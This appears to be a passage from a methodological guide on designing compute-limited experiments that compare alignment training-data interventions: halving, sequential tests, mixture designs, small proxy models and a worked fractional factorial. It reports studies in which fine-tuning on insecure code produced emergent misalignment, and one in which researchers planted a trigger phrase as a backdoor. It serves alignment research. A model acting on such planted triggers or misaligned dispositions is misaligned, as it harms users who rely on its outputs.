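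Seed noise adds to the risk. If σ is 4 points and one candidate is truly 3 points better than another, comparing one run of each ranks the worse one first 30% of the time.

The simplest protection is to keep more finalists. In *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes*, Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues (2025) recorded the full training curves of 512 advertising models for each of three architectures and simulated halving on random sets of 256. When halving ranked models by current performance and trained at least 32 finalists to the end, it kept the best model in all 100 trials. Predicting the rest of each curve also gave competitive results, but it required some complete curves as training data, and using the same compute to train extra finalists worked better. In the 16-candidate example, training the last four candidates to the end rather than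 the last two would increase the compute from 64 billion tokens to 80 billion.

A team needs more protection against dropping the best intervention early when learning curves cross often. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, compares a group of learning algorithms whose curves rarely cross with a group whose curves often do. Halving almost always picked the best or second-best algorithm in the first group but did much worse in the second.

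Another method, Hyperband, runs several versions of halving with different first rounds. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives an example in which a full run takes 81 units of compute and each cut keeps a third of the candidates. The five versions range from one that starts with 81 candidates at one unit each to the most cautious, which trains five candidates for all 81 units. A candidate that improves slowly at first has a chance in the cautious versions, but those versions cover few candidates.

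Teams that can train only one candidate at a time can also use a form of halving. In the version that *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (2024) describes, a new run continues past each checkpoint only if its score is in the top half of the scores that earlier runs had at the same point.

Near ties need extra care because halving can eliminate a candidate that would later prove better. *Faynt* (2026), a project that trains models to play the video game Super Smash Bros. Melee, used halving to choose among eight recipes for a small model. The last two differed by at most 0.0005 in prediction error through 8 billion training targets, and the one with lower weight decay won. The team kept both recipes and chose the runner-up after the two differed in stability.

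### Choosing the best recipe and estimating effects

Halving is one solution to best-arm identification, a problem named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits." A gambler has a limited number of pulls to find the machine with the highest average payout, and is judged only on the machine they recommend at the end. For a training team, an arm is a recipe, and a pull is either another run or more training of the same run.

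In the fixed-budget version, the team has a set amount of compute and tries to maximise its chance of identifying the best recipe. In the fixed-confidence version, it chooses that chance, say 95%, and keeps running experiments until it reaches it. The second version can waste compute when two recipes are nearly equal, because halving the gap between them quadruples the runs needed to separate them, even though a developer would lose almost nothing by picking either.

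A better target is then simple regret, the true score of the best recipe minus the true score of the chosen one. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (2026) uses this target for choosing among model configurations. Its stopping rule comes from a version of the problem in which the evaluator maximises the chosen configuration's score minus the total cost of evaluation. A team can use that objective only if it can say how much compute a one-point reduction in misalignment is worth.

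A design that is good for picking a winner can be poor for estimating effects. Suppose a team has three interventions, eight combinations and 16 runs. If it runs every combination twice, each main effect has a standard error of 0.5σ. Alternatively, it could run every combination once and then give the best two another four runs each. The difference between these finalists would have a standard error of σ√(2/5), or 0.63σ, compared with σ if each had only two runs. But the team would estimate the main effects less precisely. The eight first-round runs give each main effect a standard error of 0.71σ, and the later runs add little because they cover only two combinations.

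Concentrating runs on the finalists isn't always better, even when the goal is to choose the best recipe. If there are no interactions and the finalists differ in only one intervention, the difference between them is that intervention's main effect, which the balanced design estimates with a standard error of 0.5σ. If they differ in two, the balanced design's standard error is 0.71σ, and the adaptive design is more precise. Most best-arm methods treat recipes as unrelated, so a run of one gives no information about another. A factorial analysis uses runs of one recipe to help estimate others, but its estimates can be wrong if it leaves out a large interaction. A reasonable compromise is to screen with a factorial design and then run a small contest among the recipes predicted to be best. A foldover is also a second stage, but its purpose is to separate aliased effects.

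### Recent methods for allocating runs

Some newer methods use each result to choose the next recipe to try. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine search methods on the same kind of small training loop that Chavarro Polania used, but with 14 settings instead of five. Each method had 24 hours of five-minute trials, with three seeds. Random search reduced the error from 0.991 bits per byte to 0.987, and TPE, a standard adaptive method, reduced it to 0.977.

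Adaptive search therefore clearly did better in the larger space, where good recipes are harder to find by chance. Part of its advantage came from avoiding failures, since 56% of random trials ran out of memory, compared with 11% of TPE's. The best result, 0.974, came from a hybrid in which the language model Claude Opus 4.6 could override a classical algorithm's choice in 30% of trials. However, all these methods used hundreds of trials, so the results provide little evidence about how they would perform for a team that can run only a dozen.

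Fine-tuning runs take little enough compute that an experiment can combine full runs with short ones. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) tuned the data mixture and the fine-tuning settings of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model together in *Rethinking Bayesian Optimization for Co-Optimizing LLM Training Configurations*. They had 50,000 training steps, enough for 50 full runs of 1,000 steps. Their method, JoBS, spent 30,000 steps on 30 full runs and used them to train a small neural network that predicts a run's final score from its first 100 steps. It used the other 20,000 steps for 200 short runs, choosing each one based on the earlier results. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems reached 86.0%, compared with at most 75.2% when separate methods chose the data and the settings.

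Chen and colleagues found that some data mixtures made performance fall as training went on. Some older methods for stopping runs early assume steady improvement, so the team trained a flexible predictor. Too few full runs made the predictor inaccurate, and too many left little compute for the search. The best number was around 30.

*Automatic Configuration of LLM Post-Training Pipelines* (2026) similarly cuts the supervised fine-tuning stage short and predicts the final result. It limits each sequential method it compares to 15 evaluations. These studies measured task performance or prediction error. Whether a predictor would work as well for misalignment rates depends on how those rates change during training.

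### Testing after every batch of runs

Teams can also use sequential rules to decide how many seeds to run. Adding seeds one at a time and stopping as soon as the difference between two recipes is significant raises the false positive rate, because each test is another chance for a false positive. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the overall rate when every test uses the 5% level and the treatments are identical.

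| Number of tests | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 5% | 8% | 11% | 13% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 37% |

With unlimited tests the rate reaches 100%. The figures assume a normally distributed outcome with known variance, but those for other outcomes are broadly similar.

Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s for industrial quality control. His sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses, for example that an intervention does nothing and that it lowers the misalignment rate by δ points. After each result, the experimenter divides the probability of the data so far under the second hypothesis by their probability under the first. If α is the acceptable false-positive rate and β the acceptable chance of missing the effect, the experimenter accepts the second hypothesis when this ratio rises above (1 − β)/α, accepts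 the first when it falls below β/(1 − α), and otherwise collects more data.

Suppose each new seed gives a pair of runs, one with the intervention and one without, and *d* is the reduction in the misalignment rate. If *d* is normally distributed with standard deviation τ, the logarithm of the ratio is

log ratio = (δ/τ²) × Σ(d − δ/2).

Suppose σ is 4 points and the runs in a pair are uncorrelated, so τ² is 32. With δ = 5, α = 5% and β = 10%, the boundaries for the log ratio are 2.89 and −2.25. If the first five reductions are 9, 1, 8, 6 and 8 points, the log ratio after each pair is 1.02, 0.78, 1.64, 2.19 and 3.05. The last value is above the upper boundary, so the team stops after five pairs. A test with a fixed number of pairs would need 11 for the same error rates. By Wald's approximation, the sequential test needs five or six pairs on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The real average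 is somewhat higher because the ratio usually overshoots the boundary.

The saving depends on knowing σ. If σ were actually 6 points, a team using the same calculation would treat noise as strong evidence. The estimate at the stopping point also tends to exaggerate the effect, because a run of lucky results ends the experiment sooner. The mean of the five reductions above is 6.4 points, but the true figure could easily be 5.

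Testing after every pair is awkward when a cluster trains several models at once. Clinical trials usually follow a group-sequential design, with a few planned tests, each at a stricter significance level than a single test would use. Pocock's rule uses the same level every time, about 1.6% for five tests, while the O'Brien–Fleming rule starts very strict and ends close to 5%. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, a trial of when to start dialysis in intensive care, planned three O'Brien–Fleming tests at levels of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37%. It needed 560 patients, instead of 546 for a single test, to keep the same power.

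*Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* finds a similarly small increase in maximum sample size in simulations with yes-or-no outcomes. An O'Brien–Fleming design with one early test raised the maximum from 500 to between 502 and 519 per group. Unadjusted early tests raised the false-positive rate above 8% with two tests and above 11% with four.

These designs work better with hundreds of patients than with a handful of training runs. A permutation test on two groups of six runs cannot give a p-value below 2/924, or 0.22%, so passing the dialysis trial's first test would take at least seven runs per group. A team with fewer runs should usually fix the number of seeds in advance, or use Wald's test with a cautious value for σ. In either case it should publish the plan. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, recommends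 that researchers explain any interim analyses and stopping rules, and a paper about training runs could easily do the same.

All these corrections apply to new, independent runs, not to repeated tests of the same pair of models at successive checkpoints.

### When early stopping is safe for alignment outcomes

Misalignment can appear late in training. Schreiber and Goldstein evaluated checkpoints throughout about 40 steps of fine-tuning on insecure code. Seven combinations of model and seed ended up misaligned. The last checkpoint before the misalignment became significant was at step 8 in two of them and between steps 12 and 36 in the other five. At that checkpoint, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average.

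Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping at that point to avoid misalignment, which is sensible for a developer who wants only the skill. But an experimenter who saved compute by stopping every run at step 8 would have found no significant misalignment in any of the seven cases and might have wrongly concluded that the data was harmless.

No single cut-off suits every dataset or seed. Models fine-tuned on reckless medical advice showed misalignment after learning only about 39% of the task. When Qwen3-235B was fine-tuned on insecure code, its last safe checkpoint was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other.

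Tice and colleagues tested their models every 2,000 steps of midtraining (about 8.4 billion tokens) and found that base models typically reached their final misalignment rates early in that stage. A team comparing those base models could probably have stopped midtraining sooner. Choosing between the models before post-training would have been riskier, as the rates for the three unfiltered models with aligned documents show.

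| Aligned documents added | Base model | After post-training, instructions only |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| After midtraining | 0.9% | 15.2% |

A rule that dropped the worst base model would have removed the one that finished with the lowest rate. The 2-point gap between the first and last rows could be seed noise, but the midtraining-only model's fall from second place to a clear last is harder to explain that way. Early results could also have misled a screen of Lu and colleagues' web and safety branches, which looked alike until preference training.

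Stopping a run early is therefore safest for reasons unrelated to its alignment score, such as a diverging loss, a fault in the data or a collapse in ordinary ability. Before stopping runs because of their misalignment rates, a team needs evidence from its own pipeline that early rankings predict final ones. It can train a few varied candidates through every stage, save checkpoints, and compare the ranking at the proposed cut-off with the final ranking. The two rankings would match by chance one time in six with three candidates and one time in 24 with four, so four is a sensible minimum. A misalignment rate measured partway through is also weak grounds for dropping a candidate that later training might repair, or for declaring any candidate safe.

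A signal from inside the model might show when to stop, but the evidence is mixed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) looked for a sudden change in the model's internal representations that would predict the onset of emergent misalignment, but found no reproducible one. The representations drifted back and forth whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Much of the apparent misalignment also came from an artefact involving response length, which could mislead a stopping rule at any checkpoint. More promisingly, Zhang and colleagues report that a model's internal activity on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could help predict its alignment scores on them afterwards.

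The choice of test matters as much as the timing. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. After 10,000 of these examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With a system prompt about coding, which resembled the original training data, the rate was ten times as high, at 0.41%. A team that stopped the second round of training once the standard score neared zero would have missed this remaining misalignment. At a rate of 0.41%, the team would need about 730 answers under the coding prompt for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

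## Small stand-in models and several experiments in one run

A team can get more comparisons from the same compute by shortening the runs. It can also train much smaller models and assume that the data that is best for them is also best for the full-sized model. A third option is to put several experiments into a single run, which works if each experiment has its own outcome.

### 512 small models and 17 sources of text

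In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used small models to choose a blend of pretraining text. The blends drew on 17 sources in the Pile, a public text collection, and these sources included web pages, scientific papers, legal opinions, computer code and emails. They trained 512 models with 1 million parameters, each on 1 billion tokens of a different random blend. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the loss from the blend, and tested its predictions on 64 models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on 25 billion tokens. The 512 small runs together took about 2% of the compute of one large run.

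The method assumes rank invariance, which means that blends keep the same order from best to worst when the model gets larger and trains for longer, though their losses can change. Here the assumption held well enough that the blend chosen using the small models had the lowest loss of the 64. Liu and colleagues also found that adding runs improved predictions more than lengthening them. With the same total compute, 512 models trained on 0.2 billion tokens each gave better predictions than 128 models trained on 0.8 billion each.

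### Why shares of a budget need a mixture design

Unlike on/off factors, the shares of a fixed token budget can't vary independently. Raising web text from 40% to 60% takes 20 percentage points away from the other sources, and the result depends on which sources lose them. A source's share therefore has no main effect in the usual sense. Statisticians call this kind of study a mixture experiment, and they developed its methods for products such as foods, whose taste depends on the proportions of the ingredients.

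A team can treat a small addition to the training data as an on/off factor instead of using a mixture design. The aligned documents that Tice and colleagues added, for example, made up only about 1% of the training tokens, so ordinary text can fill the space when the factor is off. A team needs a mixture design when it divides a budget, such as a billion midtraining tokens, among specification documents, stories about admirable AIs and records of agents at work.

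Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, reanalysed the 512 small runs with a model that the statistician Henry Scheffé published in 1958. If x_i is the share of source i, the second-order version is

expected loss = Σ β_i x_i + Σ β_ij x_i x_j,

where the second sum covers every pair of sources. The first-order version has only the first sum. Neither has a constant term, because the shares always add up to 1 and a constant would duplicate the β_i. A negative β_ij means that a blend of the two sources has a lower loss than the weighted average of the sources alone.

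Suppose a model trained only on web text has a loss of 3.4, a model trained only on scientific papers has a loss of 4.0, and β_ij is −1.6.

| Web text | Papers | Loss without the interaction | Loss with the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 3.40 | 3.40 |
| 75% | 25% | 3.55 | 3.25 |
| 50% | 50% | 3.70 | 3.30 |
| 25% | 75% | 3.85 | 3.55 |
| 0% | 100% | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Under the first-order model, the best mix is all web text, whereas under the second-order model, loss reaches its minimum of 3.24 at about 69% web text. Three runs are enough to fit the second-order curve, one at each end and one in the middle. The interaction is four times the gap between the middle result and the average of the ends, or 4 × (3.30 − 3.70) = −1.6. With one run at each point, the standard error of the interaction is 4.9σ, so a team needs either many repeats or a precise outcome such as loss.

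### What the interactions added

With 17 sources and 136 pairs of sources, the second-order model has 153 coefficients. Mao and Du used a penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero, which left all 17 first-order terms and 63 interactions. They compared this model with the first-order one and with LightGBM, a flexible method that combines many decision trees. The table shows how well each predicted the order of new blends at three model sizes. A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order was exactly right.

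| Prediction model | 1 million parameters | 60 million | 1 billion | Pairs in the right order at 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.902 | 0.892 | 0.879 | 86% |
| Second-order | 0.937 | 0.939 | 0.975 | 94% |
| LightGBM | 0.990 | 0.986 | 0.962 | 93% |

At 1 billion parameters, the 95% confidence intervals are 0.77 to 0.94 without interactions and 0.95 to 0.99 with them, so the interactions clearly helped. The second-order model and LightGBM perform too similarly to tell apart with only 64 large models. Mao and Du also give intervals of about one point either way for the percentage of pairs, but these are too narrow because the calculation treats the 2,016 pairs as independent, although they all come from the same 64 models.

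An advantage of the second-order model is that readers can inspect its coefficients. The four largest interactions are all negative and pair web text with another source: −2.62 with scientific papers from arXiv, −2.36 with biomedical articles, −2.31 with legal opinions and −2.24 with code. Mao and Du conclude that web text is valuable mainly because it complements other sources.

Diminishing returns from web text are a simpler explanation for much of this pattern. Liu and colleagues were predicting the loss on held-out web text, and Mao and Du presumably were too, since their first-order correlations nearly match. The first portion of web text in a blend probably lowers that loss a great deal, and later portions lower it less. Because the shares in a mixture sum to one, a source's share x satisfies x² = x − Σ x·x_j, summed over all the other sources. Diminishing returns from one source therefore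 appear as equal negative interactions with every other source. Web text has strong negative interactions with at least ten sources, as this would predict. The interactions differ in size, so some of the complementarity may be real. An alignment team that found similar interactions for its synthetic documents should first check whether it had used more documents than it needed.

Mao and Du warn against reading the first-order coefficients as the results of training on one source. The lowest coefficient belongs to a collection of corporate emails, which taken literally means that a model trained only on these emails would predict web text best. The five sources with the lowest coefficients each supply about 1% of the text or less, so few of the random blends can have contained much of them, and the estimates for pure blends are extrapolations.

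### Choosing the blends

Liu and colleagues drew their blends at random. Mao and Du instead searched by computer for the set of blends that would minimize prediction variance, averaged over all possible blends, a criterion called I-optimality. They gave equal weight to the first-order and second-order models because an experimenter does not know in advance whether interactions matter. The resulting design consists mostly of single sources and 50:50 pairs, like the ends and middle of the two-source example. Random designs had about 13 times the average prediction variance.

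To estimate what this would save, Mao and Du treated their fitted second-order model as the truth. They used it to generate noisy results for the chosen blends, refitted the model to those results and ranked the blends of the 64 large models. They repeated this 1,000 times for each number of runs. With roughly 350 chosen runs, the refitted model ranked the blends as well as with the original 512. Mao and Du put the saving at about 25%. This is much smaller than the 13-fold difference in variance would suggest, probably because that figure covers extreme blends that are absent from the 64.

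The saving depends on the fitted model being right. The simulated results came from the same kind of curve the design assumes, so the test could not reveal a threshold or a three-way interaction. Nobody has trained models on the new blends. Testing single sources and 50:50 pairs is also a poor way to learn about alignment documents, which a developer might use at 1% or 5% of the total. Mao and Du recommend building practical limits into the design, which here would mean searching only blends with realistic shares.

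### Do small models pick the right data?

Later studies tested rank invariance more widely. While developing the open model Olmo 3, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, trained small models and 1-billion-parameter models on the same blends. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.89 when the small models had at least 15 million parameters, but only 0.73 when they had 1 million. Liu and colleagues had reported success with 1-million-parameter models, but the Olmix team examined their code and found that the models had closer to 15 million. Liu and colleagues had counted only parameters outside the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token and makes up most of a very small model.

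The Olmix experiments also suggest that 512 runs may be more than necessary. The number of runs required grew in proportion to the number of sources, and Chen and colleagues recommend at least 3(m + 1) runs for m sources, or 54 for 17 sources. They used a simpler prediction model, with only m + 1 coefficients to fit for each test. For the large model, a blend closer to the natural proportions of the data did better than the blend with the best predicted score, because choosing the best predicted score also favors blends whose predictions are too optimistic.

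In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) compared 25 complete data recipes instead of blends of the same sources. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each, for 1,050 models in total. With the 150-million-parameter models, which take about 2% of the compute of the largest, they identified the better of two recipes about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Eight methods that extrapolated from several sizes did no better for the same compute.

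This is well below the 94% of pairs in Mao and Du's analysis. Differences between random blends are easy to detect because some of the blends are very bad and loss is a precise outcome. Magnusson and colleagues compared sensible recipes by their accuracy on multiple-choice tests, where many of the gaps are small. They found that predictions were best for tests with little variation between seeds or large differences between recipes. The compute required also varied greatly between tests. Some of the smallest runs could predict the order on an easy science test, but on a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the only runs that did better than guessing were partly trained versions of the largest models.

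Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that DataDecide used the same training settings for every recipe, whereas a developer would tune them to the chosen data. In one of their comparisons, a small increase in the learning rate reversed the ranking of two versions of a web corpus. A simple approximation shows how this can happen. One training step with learning rate η changes the loss by about −aη + bη², where a measures how directly the data helps and b measures the harm from overshooting. Suppose a and b are 2 and 3 for one dataset and 1.5 and 0.5 for another. The first dataset lowers the loss more at η = 0.1 (by 0.170, against 0.145 for the second), but the second lowers it more at η = 0.3 (by 0.405, against 0.330 for the first).

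Wang and colleagues address this by training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the first term dominates. They tested the method on 23 recipes, tuning the large models separately for each. The rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 at the usual rates and above 0.92 at low ones. The method probably suits alignment less well, because with a tiny learning rate the ranking mostly reflects how closely the training text resembles the test text. An alignment team wants to know whether documents change behaviour in situations they do not describe, and a model that has learned so little may not show this.

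### When a small model cannot show the behaviour

Rank invariance doesn't help if the small model lacks the behaviour entirely. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment with insecure code, the two open models that became misaligned with both seeds each had more than 200 billion parameters. The correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for medical data. A team that used an 8-billion-parameter model to compare ways of preventing this misalignment would probably find that every method appeared to work, even if some were useless. The models came from four families and differed in more than size, so 200 billion is not a firm threshold.

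Other behaviours appear in smaller models. *aiXamine* (2026), a set of safety, security and privacy tests, found that safety scores within model families rose with size and levelled off at around 4 billion parameters. It compared finished models and did not test changes to their training data. Lu and colleagues measured large differences in refusal at only 1 billion parameters, and Tice and colleagues measured large effects on multiple-choice questions at 6.9 billion. But OpenAI tested similar documents in a different model and pipeline and found smaller effects. Tice and colleagues say it is still unknown how the effects of pretraining interventions change with model size and whether a fixed quantity of documents is enough for larger models.

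Fitting a trend to several small models does not fully solve the problem. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, considers how much alignment work it takes to keep a model equally safe as its capability N grows. If the total is a sum of power laws, extrapolating from small models underestimates how fast it grows at large scale. For example, if the work is 10N^0.5 + 0.1N^1.5, it is 10.1 at N = 1 and 34.8 at N = 10. A single power law through those two points predicts about 410 at N = 1,000, but the true figure is about 3,480, because the second term is small at first but makes up most of the total by then. Canale makes no claim about whether current frontier models follow such a pattern.

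More sensitive measurements can help but introduce a different problem. In DataDecide, small models could not solve programming problems, so accuracy was useless for ranking recipes. Ranking them by the probability the models gave to the correct answer still identified the better recipe about 80% of the time. If an alignment team measures the probability of the misaligned answer in the same way, training on any documents about AI may raise it, along with the probability of the aligned answer, because the model is more familiar with the subject. Comparing the two probabilities avoids this, but in DataDecide, measures that included wrong answers were often no better than accuracy for small models.

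Before relying on a small model, a team should check that the model misbehaves at a rate well above zero without any intervention, and that an intervention with a large known effect changes that rate. If both checks succeed, the team can train small and large models with a few varied recipes and compare how the recipes rank at each size.

### Ten experiments in one training run

A small model reduces the compute per run, while combining experiments reduces the number of runs. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) put ten experiments into one run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They trained it on 210 billion tokens, which took 15 days on eight H100 chips, or 2,880 GPU-hours. Ten separate runs would have taken 28,800 GPU-hours. The experiments together altered 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the data. Their baseline was an existing open model with the same starting weights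 and the same data order, apart from the alterations.

In one experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk added texts about fictional entities, such as a Martian government, and tested whether the model could answer questions about them. In another, they replaced 0.09% of the data with arithmetic puzzles, and the model became much better at such puzzles. In a third, they planted a trigger phrase that made the model repeat its prompt. Five of the ten experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five reproduced the main findings. For example, including test questions and their answers four times in the training data inflated the model's score on them by about one point, and including them 144 times inflated it by 19 points. Two of the other experiments only inserted data for later research, so Bordt and Pawelczyk report no results for them.

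The alterations hardly affected the model otherwise. Its loss on held-out text was 2.6100, compared with 2.6088 for the unaltered model, and its accuracy on 10,000 unaltered test questions was 55.2%, compared with 55.5%.

Some experiments had their own controls within the run. To compare two ways of detecting whether a text was in the training data, Bordt and Pawelczyk randomly assigned 4,000 conversations to each of two treatments and kept another 4,000 out of training. Each conversation is a separate experimental unit, so a single model contains thousands of them. The results still describe one model, and another seed might have given different ones. The successful replications make this less worrying, as do the several effects that also appeared in models with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters. But most effects grew with model size, and the benefit of the arithmetic puzzles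 appeared only at 546 million parameters and above.

### Testing for dependence before training

Combining experiments is valid only if they are independent, meaning that each would have the same outcome without the others. Bordt and Pawelczyk check this beforehand with a method they call continual pretraining dependence testing.

1. Take a checkpoint from partway through an existing training run. They used one after 100,000 steps, or 210 billion tokens.
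2. Train it for another 100 steps, about 210 million tokens, with data from one experiment replacing about 1% of the text.
3. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments, and subtract their values without any added data. This gives one row of a table.
4. Go back to the checkpoint and repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other experiments. The diagonal of the table then shows each experiment's effect on its own outcome, and the other entries show its effects on the rest.
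5. Add a final row by training on the data from all the experiments at once, and compare it with the diagonal.
6. Train the checkpoint for 2,000 steps without any experiment, measuring the outcomes repeatedly, to see how much they fluctuate on their own.

The short runs use about 1% as many tokens as the full run, and step 6 adds another 2%.

Bordt and Pawelczyk applied the method to ten standard benchmarks to show that it can detect dependence. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy raised the score on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points, and many other pairs of benchmarks also affected each other. They then tested nine of the ten experiments and found no significant effect of any experiment on another's outcome. The final row was also close to the diagonal. They got similar results with a later checkpoint and with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

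They could not test the tenth experiment, which examined whether a model can complete passages it has never seen word for word. The checkpoint had already been trained on the passages, and another 100 steps without them would not make it forget them.

The test can also miss interactions, in which experiment A changes the effect of B's data, and this gap matters for alignment. Each off-diagonal entry shows what A does to B's outcome when B's data is absent, so an interaction can appear only in the final row, where several might cancel. To find an interaction like the one between documents and fine-tuning in Li and colleagues' cheese experiment, a team would have to add a short run with both sets of data for each pair it suspects. Even these runs would miss interactions that appear only after post-training. Because step 6 follows a single run, its fluctuations also do not include variation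 between seeds.

### Why one misalignment score is not enough

As a factorial design with ten factors, Bordt and Pawelczyk's study used only two of the 1,024 possible combinations, all experiments off and all experiments on. All ten factors change together between the two runs, so their main effects are aliases of one another. The design still works because each experiment has a separate outcome that the others do not affect. For example, the score on questions about the Martian government depends only on the texts about that government.

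Alignment data interventions usually affect the same outcome. Suppose a team puts filtering, aligned documents and specification documents into one run, and the misalignment rate falls by 40 points. If the interventions don't interact, their effects add up to 40 points, but the team can't tell from this run how much each one contributed. One might have no effect or even raise the rate. Adding evaluation questions doesn't help, because all three interventions affect every answer. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviour or when one changes a large part of the data.

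Controls within the run are also hard to arrange, because an alignment intervention is supposed to generalise. Tice and colleagues' aligned documents also worked on the textbook questions, which the documents did not cover, so a team that wrote documents for half of its test questions and used the other half as a control would greatly underestimate the effect.

One run can still include several alignment experiments if their outcomes are specific enough. For example, a team could combine documents about a preference for cream cheese with a charter for assigning ships to trade routes, then measure cheese choices and shipping decisions separately. The team should run the dependence test first, including a short run with both sets of documents. If either set affects the other's outcome, or the effects change when both are present, the team needs separate runs for the different combinations.

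## A worked budget: five alignment interventions and sixteen runs

When several interventions affect the same misalignment rate, a team has to train different combinations of them to learn what each one does. This section uses a hypothetical experiment with invented effects and noise levels. The team has five candidate interventions and can afford 16 full runs, which would cost $560,000 at Tice and colleagues' estimate of $35,000 each.

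| Letter | Intervention | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| F | Filtering out documents about misaligned AI | Pretraining |
| A | Adding documents about aligned AIs | Pretraining and midtraining |
| S | Adding documents about the model specification | Midtraining |
| P | Altering the prompts in the fine-tuning data | Fine-tuning |
| E | Adding extra safety examples | Fine-tuning |

The outcome is the percentage of test questions on which the finished model chooses the misaligned action. The team assumes a run-to-run standard deviation σ of 3 percentage points. A few earlier runs can give only a rough estimate of σ, so the team repeats the calculations for 1 and 6 points.

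### Five designs compared

| Design | Runs | Standard error of one effect if σ is 1, 3 or 6 | What the design aliases | Comparisons left to estimate noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 16 | 0.9, 2.6, 5.2 | Each effect with all its interactions | 10 |
| Full factorial | 32 | 0.4, 1.1, 2.1 | Nothing | 16, if higher-order interactions are negligible |
| Half fraction | 16 | 0.5, 1.5, 3.0 | Two-factor with three-factor interactions | None |
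| Quarter fraction, run twice | 16 | 0.5, 1.5, 3.0 | Main effects with two-factor interactions | 8 |
| Quarter fraction, then its foldover | 16 | 0.5, 1.5, 3.0 | Some two-factor interactions with each other | 2, if three-factor interactions are negligible |

The full factorial would cost $1.12 million, twice the budget. The one-factor-at-a-time figure assumes arms of equal size, but 16 runs don't divide equally among six arms. Six baseline runs and two runs of each intervention would fit the budget, and each estimated effect would have a standard error of 2.4 points when σ is 3.

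The last three designs are equally precise because they have the same number of runs. Running the quarter fraction twice gives two results for each combination, but each combination counts for twice as much in the estimate as in the half fraction, and the two changes cancel. Chen (2026), in *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization*, proves a general version of this. If the aliased effects vary from unit to unit, a fraction can be somewhat more precise, averaged over the possible fractions, than the full design with the same number of units, but the usual error estimate does not reflect the gain.

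Interactions are harder to measure than main effects. With 16 balanced runs and a σ of 3 points, the standard error is 1.5 points for a main effect and 3 points for a difference of differences. An effect must be about 2.8 standard errors for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. That is 4.2 points for a main effect and 8.4 for a difference of differences. The thresholds fall to 1.4 and 2.8 points if σ is 1, and rise to 8.4 and 16.8 if σ is 6. In Tice and colleagues' base models, the difference of differences between filtering and aligned documents was 8.8 points, just above the 8.4-point threshold for a σ of 3.

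The half fraction has the least troublesome aliases, so a team that is certain to complete all 16 runs should normally choose it. But no balanced selection of eight of its rows separates all five main effects from one another, so the team would learn little if it had to stop halfway. The quarter fraction and its foldover allow a useful interim analysis after eight runs, so this team chooses them. Neither design gives a good estimate of noise. With only two comparisons left over, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the estimate, so the team needs to estimate σ from earlier repeated runs.

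### The sixteen rows

| Run | Seed | F | A | S | P | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | − | − | + | − | − |
| 2 | 1 | − | − | + | + | + |
| 3 | 1 | + | − | − | + | − |
| 4 | 1 | + | − | − | − | + |
| 5 | 1 | − | + | − | + | − |
| 6 | 1 | − | + | − | − | + |
| 7 | 1 | + | + | + | − | − |
| 8 | 1 | + | + | + | + | + |
| 9 | 2 | + | + | − | + | + |
| 10 | 2 | + | + | − | − | − |
| 11 | 2 | − | + | + | − | + |
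| 12 | 2 | − | + | + | + | − |
| 13 | 2 | + | − | + | − | + |
| 14 | 2 | + | − | + | + | − |
| 15 | 2 | − | − | − | + | + |
| 16 | 2 | − | − | − | − | − |

In runs 1 to 8, S equals both the product FA and the product PE. Runs 9 to 16 repeat those runs in the same order with every sign reversed. Run 8 is the model with all five interventions, and run 16 is the baseline with none.

The first eight runs alias every main effect with at least one two-factor interaction: F with AS, A with FS, P with SE, E with SP, and S with both FA and PE. After all 16 runs, the main effects and the four interactions that involve S are not aliased with one another or with any other two-factor interaction. The other six interactions remain aliased in pairs: FA with PE, FP with AE, and FE with AP. The team chose to separate the interactions that involve the specification documents (S) because published experiments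 suggest that the documents' effect depends strongly on the later fine-tuning.

Each half of the table has its own seed, so the seeds act as blocks, as in the pea trial. The team loses only its estimate of the three-factor interaction FAS, which is aliased with SPE. If runs that share a seed have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error of a main effect falls from 1.5 to 1.3 points. Within each half, the team trains the models in random order.

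### A decision after eight runs

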